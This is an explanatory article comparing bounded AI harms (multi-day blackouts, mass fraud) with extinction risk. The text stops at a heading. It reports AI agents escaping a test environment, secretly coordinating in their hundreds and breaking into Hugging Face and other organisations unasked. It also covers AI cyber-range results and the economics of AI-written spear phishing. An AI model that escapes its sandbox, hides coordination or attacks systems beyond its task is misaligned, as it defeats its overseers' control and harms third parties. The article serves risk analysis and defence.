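# Blackouts, fraud and election interference: bounded AI catastrophes compared with extinction risk

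## What is being compared, and how the dispute arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the public attention to the field concerns one possible outcome, human extinction. Critics object that this leaves too little attention for severe disasters that could come soon but from which a society would recover. Their usual examples are power cuts lasting several days, coordinated financial fraud and interference in elections.

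A bounded catastrophe causes large losses from which society can recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover or to shape its future. Both are tail risks, meaning unlikely outcomes far worse than the usual one. "Mundane tail risk" is the chance of a bounded catastrophe through ordinary systems such as power grids, banks and elections.

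The critics object to extinction framing, the habit of presenting AI risk mainly as the chance that AI kills everyone. They say it causes crowding out, meaning that it reduces the attention, money or legislation that other concerns would otherwise get. Whether this objection matters depends partly on how the expected losses compare. An expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its loss, added up over all outcomes, so an unlikely disaster can outweigh a likely one if it is bad enough.

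### A scale of harms

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into three groups by severity. The first is individual and local harms, which are already happening. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The second is catastrophic risks, which would affect about 10% of the world's population across a wide area but allow eventual recovery. The third is existential risks, from which humanity could not recover. The table splits the least severe group in two and adds a level for disasters on the scale of one country.

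| Step | Example | Rough size | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual harm | A biased algorithm refuses someone a loan | One person or a few | Usually possible |
| Local harm | An AI failure cuts off power in one region | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of people affected | Yes |
| Bounded catastrophe, one country | A cyberattack disables a large country's banks | Tens or hundreds of millions affected | Yes, at great cost |
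| Bounded catastrophe, worldwide | A pandemic like the influenza of 1918 | 50 to 100 million deaths | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent rule by a regime that nobody can remove | All 8 billion people alive, and the generations after them | No |

The 10% threshold, now more than 800 million people, counts people affected rather than people killed. The 1918 influenza, which Grey and Segerie give as a historical example, killed roughly 3 to 6% of the people then alive and meets the threshold only because it made several times that many ill. Some of their AI examples do not obviously meet it. They count an attack that cripples one nation's financial system as catastrophic, yet the United States has about 4% of the world's population. Only India and China have enough people for a disaster confined to one country to qualify.

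Long power cuts, large frauds and subverted elections therefore tend to fit neither category, because they are too big to be local and too small to reach a tenth of humanity. Defining a bounded catastrophe by recovery includes them, but it makes the category very wide, covering both a week without electricity and the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Any comparison has to include numbers, because the label alone indicates little about size.

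The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose grid Grey and Segerie reproduce, instead separates how many people a harm reaches from how badly it hurts each of them. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational and pan-generational, the last covering almost everyone who will ever live. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A long power cut would be local and, for most people, endurable, but it would be crushing for a patient whose ventilator stops. Extinction ranks highest on both scales. Legislators use other thresholds, set in deaths and dollars. Some researchers doubt that existential harm is a separate category, since many smaller harms might accumulate into an existential one.

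### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement groups extinction with less severe risks, since most pandemics, and probably most nuclear wars, would leave survivors able to rebuild.

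In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the drafters acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". They explained that people found the most severe of these hard to raise in public, and that the statement was brief in order to open up discussion. So the signatories singled out extinction risk without denying the other harms.

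The objections began the same day. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, noted that the British prime minister's office and a White House strategy document had already taken up extinction risk that year. They argued in their subtitle that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. They also held that the term "global priorities" should be kept for the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. In July the magazine *Noema* published a longer reply, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, researchers from Google and two Montreal universities. They feared that the prospect of a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would distract regulators and researchers from more pressing risks.

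The neglected harms that Richards and colleagues named were mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse, effects on workers, privacy, biased decisions and cybersecurity. Several of these are steady, diffuse harms rather than disasters. Two overlap with blackouts, fraud and election interference: disinformation, which can affect elections, and cybersecurity, which can affect power grids and banks.

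The argument continued quietly for three years, then intensified after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into computers that nobody had asked them to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026), the independent evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, which limits what the episode shows about models in ordinary use. Within weeks, Meta and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed break-ins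 of their own.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. His posts, in which he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) gives his own estimate as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to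 pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand and control them. The second was that the Hugging Face swarm, though it proved harmless, had shown a kind of misbehaviour that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might use a persistent botnet to take over "the entire internet", causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI grew more powerful.

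The essay proposed three steps:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

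"Pacing" here means taking enough time to make each model safe, not stopping. Amodei wanted companies to do this and outsiders to confirm that they had.

Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. The next day, President Trump played down the need for checks on AI development, though he conceded that some regulation was necessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, especially with the leading company in charge. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the preceding ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible".

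At the end of November, Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation. Its premise was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

### Size and date

"Bounded" describes the size of a loss and "near-term" describes when it would happen, so a risk can be one without the other. Election interference is both. Mass unemployment that arrived decades from now, and to which economies eventually adapted, would be bounded but not near-term. Coxon's estimate concerns an unbounded loss that might come within ten years.

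In 2023 the critics took extinction to be both unlikely and far off, so the two claims were easy to conflate. The *Noema* essay's summary places it "in the distant future". By September 2026 people inside the leading companies were dating it to the current decade. A critic who accepts those dates has to dispute extinction's probability and can no longer set it aside as a problem for later. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputed it in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), saying that the hype around existential risk exceeded the likelihood. Veiga found no consensus on that likelihood, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes the probability and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

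Harm can also come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a model with expert knowledge of biology, but mediocre at everything else, could already help someone make a new biological weapon. That danger may be near, and the harm would not necessarily stay small.

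### Where a seizure of the internet would fall

Amodei's forecast, the most widely repeated claim of September 2026, describes a bounded catastrophe, although people read it as part of a debate about extinction. World output exceeds $110 trillion a year, so damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars would be less than 1% of one year's output.

About six billion people use the internet, however, so a takeover that disrupted even a fifth of them would pass Grey and Segerie's 10% threshold without necessarily killing anyone. The harm to each person would depend on what the attacker did with its control. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says the useful question is what "take over" means operationally.

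A botnet is a set of devices that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, often without the owners noticing. Botnets are an old problem. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese column on Amodei's warning, reports that in March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, and their operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks. The internet as a whole kept working. A larger botnet that only slowed websites and extorted companies would be a costly nuisance, but one that stopped payments, hospital systems and grid controls for weeks would kill people and rank much higher among bounded catastrophes.

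The security specialists Sabin interviewed mostly doubted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. The internet runs on many different networks, which makes a single takeover hard to picture. A swarm also needs more computing power than an ordinary botnet. The provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the machines. The smaller version of the forecast has more support. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, thought swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

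A seizure of the internet would become an existential catastrophe only if it led to something else, such as permanent control over the systems people need to live, or a weapon that leaves no survivors. Amodei hinted at such a path, without describing it, when he remarked that the damage would keep growing as AI improved.

### Three positions

Lazar and colleagues, Richards and colleagues and, more recently, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argue that bounded and present harms are more urgent than extinction risk and should get scarce money and attention first. All three accept that advanced AI might one day threaten humanity.

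Coxon puts extinction first, as does Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks controlling superintelligent AI is the problem that needs the most time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown.

Transformer and Amodei favor working on bounded catastrophes and extinction risk together. Transformer warns that narrow systems could do great harm soon, but also treats AGI as a separate danger. Amodei lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside the loss of control over AI.

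## Power cuts lasting days

Engineers understand long power cuts better than the critics' other two examples. Investigators have published detailed accounts of grid collapses and of attacks on grids. In the confirmed cases, cyberattacks have cut off electricity for a few hours at most. Cuts lasting days or months have come from storms, extreme cold, missiles and, in one American county, gunfire. For AI to turn a cyberattack on a grid into a bounded catastrophe, it would have to make the power cut last days rather than hours.

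### How a grid keeps its balance and loses it

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to generate almost exactly what customers use, second by second. Grid frequency shows whether the two are in balance. It is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Conventional power stations use heavy turbines that all turn in step. When customers draw more than the stations supply, the missing energy comes from the turbines' rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency.

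The initial speed of that drop is f × P / (2 × H × S), where f is the normal frequency, P the missing power, S the total capacity of the spinning machines, and H the number of seconds their kinetic energy could supply that capacity. If P is a tenth of S on a 50-hertz grid, and H is four seconds, the frequency initially falls by about 0.6 hertz per second. European grids begin automatically cutting off blocks of customers (load shedding) at 49 hertz. The frequency in this example would reach that level in under two seconds if nothing else reacted. Usually turbines and batteries raise their output at once, and control-room staff call up reserves over the following minutes.

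Voltage needs separate control. It varies from place to place and depends on reactive power, a flow that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines but delivers no usable energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and long lines that carry little current raise it by producing reactive power.

Relays disconnect lines and generators to keep them from burning out. Each disconnection shifts load onto other equipment, and if that disconnects too, the failure can cascade. In August 2003 a few heavily loaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut off. The current moved to other lines, which then overloaded, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Operators guard against cascading failures by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component.

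The grid of Spain and Portugal met that standard in every calculation operators made on the morning of 28 April 2025, according to Digital Substation. It collapsed at 12:33. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reconstructs the collapse. Operators had spent part of the morning damping oscillations, which reduced the load on lines and raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. At 12:32:57 Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 megawatts across five provinces. Plants that shut off stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants shut off. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The timeline in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* puts the complete collapse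 three seconds later.

The panel found several causes. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected themselves. Many wind and solar plants held reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Staff had to switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and they had only about 58% of that capacity running at 12:32. Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it corrects falling frequency and the problem was excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

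The three losses add up to about 2,000 megawatts. The continental European grid keeps enough fast reserve to absorb a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so it would have withstood them on most days. How much an attacker has to disable therefore depends heavily on the state of the grid at the time, and the effect of any attack is hard to predict, even for the attacker.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. Restarting a grid after a total blackout, called a black start, begins with the few that can start alone, mainly hydroelectric plants and some gas turbines. Each one energises a nearby line and supplies a few customers, forming a small separate grid called an island. Operators have to match supply and demand in each island separately, with few turbines to steady it. If they reconnect too many customers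 at once, the island collapses and they have to start again. Once two islands run at the same frequency and in step, operators can join them.

Spain and Portugal also had neighbours whose grids still had power. The first main line from France was working again at 12:44 and the link from Morocco at 13:04, and Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun their black starts by 13:30. Portugal's first black-start station did not start until 16:11. Power Peak Digest describes failed first attempts and lines that kept tripping. Portugal restored its transmission grid at 00:22 the next day, and Spain at 04:00. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand.

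Some areas were without power for up to 16 hours, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that restoring it that quickly was considered a masterstroke for an outage of that size. The equipment was intact, the weather was mild and nobody was working against the repair crews.

### What turns hours into days

How long a power cut lasts depends most on whether equipment is broken. Staff can close an open switch within minutes of reaching it, but replacing a large transformer often takes two years or more, because it can weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers build it to order. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for about four days.

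Heavy damage to a power system more typically leads to weeks of rationing than to weeks without any power, as Ukraine shows on a national scale. In late September 2026 Russia began a new campaign of strikes on Ukraine's energy system, and on 26 October the Ukrainian news site h.ua reported new outages in six regions. Because equipment was damaged, operators rationed power to industrial users and cut off households in some regions on a published hourly schedule. People can plan around a schedule, which matters for anyone who depends on a lift or a dialysis machine.

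Backup power and communications are the other limit. Hospitals, waterworks and mobile-phone masts switch to batteries or diesel when the grid fails. A mast's battery may last only a few hours, and diesel generators need fuel from depots whose pumps also run on electricity. Repair crews and control rooms have to talk to each other throughout, so restoration slows down once the phones fail. The Iberian investigators made communication one of their restoration topics, and Particle News reports a proposed standard of at least 24 hours of resilient communications. The investigators also want more black-start testing, which T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* says should happen regularly.

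### Deaths and costs

Few death certificates mention a power cut, so researchers compare the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell did this for New York City in the 2003 blackout, which lasted a little over a day there. They found about 90 extra deaths, or roughly 11 per million residents. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by about a quarter. At the same rate, a one-day blackout in a country of 60 million would cause nearly 700 deaths. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one hot day in one city, but it is much higher than a count of obvious victims would suggest.

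Longer cuts have killed more people in total, though not obviously more per day. George Washington University researchers estimated 2,975 excess deaths in Puerto Rico in the five months or so after Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in 2017. That is about six per million residents per day, but the estimate includes people the storm killed in other ways, and some areas regained power before the period ended. In Texas, where a winter storm in February 2021 left more than four million homes without power, the state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. Season and temperature may matter as much as the length of the cut.

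Costs vary even more. The American and Canadian investigators of the 2003 blackout cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States, or about $100 to $250 for each American affected. Spain's main business federation put the 2025 blackout at €1.6 billion, roughly €33 per resident. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated $80 billion to $130 billion for the Texas storm, but that includes burst pipes and other storm damage. If losses grew in proportion to time, the first two estimates would imply a cost of $15 billion to $100 billion for a week without power for 60 million people. Losses probably grow less evenly, because a short cut merely delays some shopping and factory work, while a longer one can spoil food, bankrupt firms and cause water supplies to fail.

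### Power cuts caused by attack

The table sets the best-documented attacks beside the Iberian blackout, which was not one.

| Event | Who lost power | For how long | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | Staff switched substations back on by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city | About 1 hour | Staff again restored power by hand |
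| Iberia, April 2025 (no attack) | Mainland Spain and Portugal | Up to 16 hours | Intact equipment, black starts and help from neighbours |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Nobody | No cut | The farms kept generating without remote control |
| Two Polish heat and power plants, December 2025 | No reported customers | A brief stop at the smaller plant | Security software at one, quick operators at the other |

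The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was the first publicly confirmed cyberattack to cause a power cut. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes, attributes it to Sandworm, a Russian state group. The attackers broke into the networks of three electricity distribution companies, disconnected substations and wiped computers. They flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly. The effect on the companies was much worse, and their control systems were still not working normally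 months later.

In 2016 attackers disabled a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that operated the switches itself. Analysts at the security company Dragos later concluded that the hour-long blackout was not the main aim, and that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that equipment would suffer lasting damage when staff restored the power. If Dragos is right, a state group tried and failed ten years ago to turn an outage of hours into one of weeks.

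The Polish attacks took place on 29 December 2025, in cold and snow. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, likens them to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because their only purpose was destruction. At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the distribution operators. The farms kept generating power, and CERT Polska calculated that even losing all of them at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Intruders had also spent months inside the network of a large plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. When they released a wiper, which is software that destroys data, the plant's security software blocked it.

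CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The attackers reached the operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, and shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment. Operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

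Power came back quickly after the Ukrainian attacks because the attackers had mostly opened switches and wiped computers, leaving transformers and lines intact. Staff also knew how to run substations manually. Highly automated grids with few people near the substations might take longer to recover. In January 2024, a malware attack on heating had worse effects than the attacks on electricity, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv without heat for about two days in freezing weather.

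No confirmed cyberattack in 2026 has caused a long power cut. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) relays a November press report, but nobody had confirmed the cause. An October intrusion at a Colorado electric cooperative disrupted billing and telephones (Topping, 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*). In early December hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor, but missiles and drones had caused the power outages, and the hackers only took away a site residents used to cope with them (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, found no confirmed common cause for the American technology outages of November.

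Hackers still try to disrupt power supplies. Sweden's civil defence minister disclosed in April 2026 that pro-Russian hackers had tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant a year earlier, according to the SANS Institute, a security training body. In December the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group known for attacks on American water utilities, had begun a campaign against the energy sector. Geller (2026) reports in *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers* that the company considers the group bolder and more destructive than before.

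### What AI gives an attacker

Breaking into a network has rapidly become easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete alone with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly a sixfold increase a year instead of a threefold one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks in the test suite, so the suite was too easy to measure its ability properly.

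AISI responded with harder cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack exercises. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a research company's network, not a power company's, and its builders planted no route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try a hundred networks for about $17,000.

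Real networks should be harder to attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, the machines lacked the most recent security patches, no staff were watching for intruders, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. But real companies also have leftover old systems and users who make mistakes, and the range had neither. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, responded to the result by telling every organisation to reassess its risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

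Making intrusion easier matters most if a lack of skill has been holding attackers back, which was hardly the case in Poland. The wind and solar farms had logins without multi-factor authentication, and many devices still had their factory passwords. The attackers did put in time, and were active in the large plant's network from March 2025. AI reduces that labour, so a group that could once prepare one target might prepare dozens, and groups that never had the staff might try. Criminals may not want to, because they make money from stolen data and ransoms, and a regional blackout brings a police and military response that few of them would welcome. The more likely newcomers are small states and political groups already attacking utilities with modest tools.

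AI may also make attacks less likely to stop when one step fails. CERT Polska saw signs that the attackers had partly automated the destruction at the farms, and that the process stopped within a section of the network once one attempt failed. Some machines with non-standard passwords survived. By contrast, when something failed, the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, tested them and repaired their own tools.

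The intrusions that AI companies disclosed in summer 2026 suggest that an AI agent could attack a power grid without anyone ordering it to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, after which Anthropic reported that its own had breached three organisations. An agent that strayed into a utility's network could disable something important without planning to cause a blackout. A single accident like this would probably resemble the Polish turbine case, with a fault at one site and staff present. A long national outage would require damage at many sites at about the same time. The Hugging Face episode is relevant to that risk mainly because hundreds of agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to.

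### From office networks to power equipment

Most of this evidence concerns office networks. A utility's operational technology usually sits on a separate network, often with old and unusual devices, so an intruder can cripple the office without cutting the power, as happened at the Colorado cooperative. But an attack on office computers can still interrupt service. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its main fuel pipeline for several days after ransomware hit its business computers, although the attackers had not reached the pipeline controls.

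AISI has one range that tests the step directly, called Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the office part of the range, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model soon completed the whole range in three of ten attempts.

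That shows models can work with industrial systems, but not that they could cause a blackout. Cooling Tower was undefended, and the model had access from the start. Taking control of one simulated plant is also far from bringing down a grid. To do that, an attacker would need to know which plants matter at that hour and how the relays and the control room will respond. Even Spain's own engineers did not foresee how 2,000 megawatts would affect the grid in April 2025.

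Lasting damage is even harder to cause. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed it was physically possible in a 2007 test, when they wrecked a diesel generator by remote command. But the 2016 attempt near Kyiv apparently failed, and there has been no public case since of hackers destroying large grid equipment. AI that can reason about both physics and software could help attackers cause such damage. No public evaluation measures this ability, and it is probably the most useful thing a new one could test, since it determines whether AI threatens to cause blackouts lasting hours or weeks.

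### What AI gives a defender

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they start with an advantage because they own the network, can search all of it openly, and can fix what they find. An AI assistant could have listed many of the weaknesses in Poland in an afternoon. One setting that helped the attackers get into the smaller plant let outside devices communicate with each other on private mobile networks. CERT Polska found that this setting was common among Polish organisations. An operator with a capable model might have found it before the attackers did.

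AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a law firm's briefing. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI argued that such models could help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but AISI, which does not sell models, also says that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities.

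AI may improve detection as much as repair. In Poland the intruders got deep into the large plant's network, and the defence succeeded only at the last step, when software recognised the wiper. Suspicious activity had gone on for months by then, and a model that reads logs all day might have raised the alarm much earlier. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, describes a tool that lets infrastructure operators study suspicious files away from live systems and then writes a report on how the malware works. Researchers have also begun testing attack and defence together. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) puts AI defenders in the network that an AI attacker is trying to enter, and AISI plans to add active defences to its own ranges.

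Flaws in grid equipment are harder to fix than to find. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours and to expose less of their equipment to the internet. An office can install an update overnight, but a substation controller may be decades old and many miles from the nearest engineer, and operators can't take it out of service until the grid can run without it. Some of the Polish controllers had a feature that checks whether an update is genuine, but nobody had turned it on. AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws faster but speeds up repairs much less, so for some years grid operators may know about more flaws than they can fix.

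The best-proven defence is still staff who can work without the computers, a skill operators can practise. Computer Weekly reports that in the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, a NATO exercise, 16 teams had to protect a real, physical power-generation system under live attack. Spare transformers, fuel for backup generators and tested black starts also shorten an outage, regardless of the attacker's skill.

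### AI in the control room

AI could also cause a power cut by making mistakes in running the grid. Operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, usually as advice that a person can overrule. The risk grows as software takes over switching decisions, or as many operators rely on the same model and so make the same error at the same time. Ordinary software contributed to a blackout in 2003, when an alarm system failed in an Ohio control room and staff did not realise for more than an hour that they were losing the grid.

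Too little automation can also be dangerous. In Spain, switching the remaining reactors by hand took longer than the collapse did, and a fast automatic controller might have saved the system. Such a controller does not need a general-purpose AI model, and engineers can test a simple controller far more thoroughly than they can test such a model. Research on broader uses of AI is at an early stage. NLR (2026), an American national laboratory, says its grid test range can help answer questions such as how to protect a modern grid "with, of, and from AI".

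## Financial fraud at scale and shocks to the banking system

Critics who list financial fraud among the disasters AI could cause often fail to distinguish small thefts from very many people from a single shock that stops payments or starts a bank run. The thefts can add up to billions of dollars a year, but the total is about as predictable as a country's bill for car accidents, and no bank closes because of it. Only the single shock is plainly a tail risk, because it is rare and can hurt people who never dealt with a fraudster.

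### The cost of deceiving one person

Phishing messages trick people into handing over a password or money, or into running harmful software. Most are crude, and everyone gets the same one. Spear phishing targets one person with details that make the request believable, such as the name of the victim's bank or boss. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that labour costs have kept spear phishing rare. Someone has to study each victim for hours or days, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, and most victims never pay, so only wealthy targets are worth the effort. Carlini expects language models to cut that cost to a tiny fraction, because a model can look up everything a person has written online, write a convincing message and keep up a long conversation.

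A simple formula shows why the cost matters so much:

profit per target = success rate × average take − cost per target

Suppose that 2% of targets fall for the fraud and lose $2,000 each, an average of $40 per target. If researching each target costs $200, the fraudster loses an average of $160 per target, but if a model does the research for $1, the fraudster earns $39. To break even, the fraudster must take an amount from each victim equal to the research cost divided by the success rate. Using the model lowers that amount from $10,000 to $50, so almost anybody becomes worth targeting, not only people with substantial savings.

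As an illustration, fraudsters who took an average of $40 per target would need 25 million targets to steal $1 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe in some AI laws. About 2% of the targets, or 500,000 people, would lose money. If the targets made their decisions independently, the number of victims would typically vary by only about 700, so the loss would be predictable enough to be a running cost, however large it grew.

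Fraud losses stop being independent when one flaw exposes many victims at once. Carlini imagines a bank that lets a model approve business loans. Someone discovers how to fool the model, and hundreds or thousands of people obtain fraudulent loans of a few million dollars each. A thousand loans of $3 million would cost the bank $3 billion, possibly before anyone noticed, which is much closer to a tail event.

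The formula leaves out some of fraudsters' costs. They need accounts to receive the money and people to move it on, and AI does less to reduce these costs. Success rates fall as banks, email filters and the public learn to recognise a trick. Commercial models usually refuse to help with fraud, though a criminal can run an open model instead. Some fraudsters already had cheap labour. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment scams that crime groups in Southeast Asia run with the forced labour of trafficked people. A model saves those groups far less than $200 per target. However, Carlini thinks success rates could rise, because developers already know how to train models to produce what people respond to.

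### How often AI-written phishing works

In controlled simulations, roughly 9% to 20% of people fall for a phishing message, according to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written messages on 101 volunteers. When a model did both the research and the writing, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university, in which messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well when a model wrote them as when communications professionals did.

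In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, against 3.77 for a comparison set of phishing emails. They also found the AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were, with a correlation of −0.49. That fits Carlini's argument, since adding personal detail used to take hours of research.

These experiments measure clicks and impressions rather than financial losses. If 54% of targets click and 2% lose money, only one clicker in 27 loses money. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings to measure the success rate in the formula, so it remains a guess.

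### The Arup case

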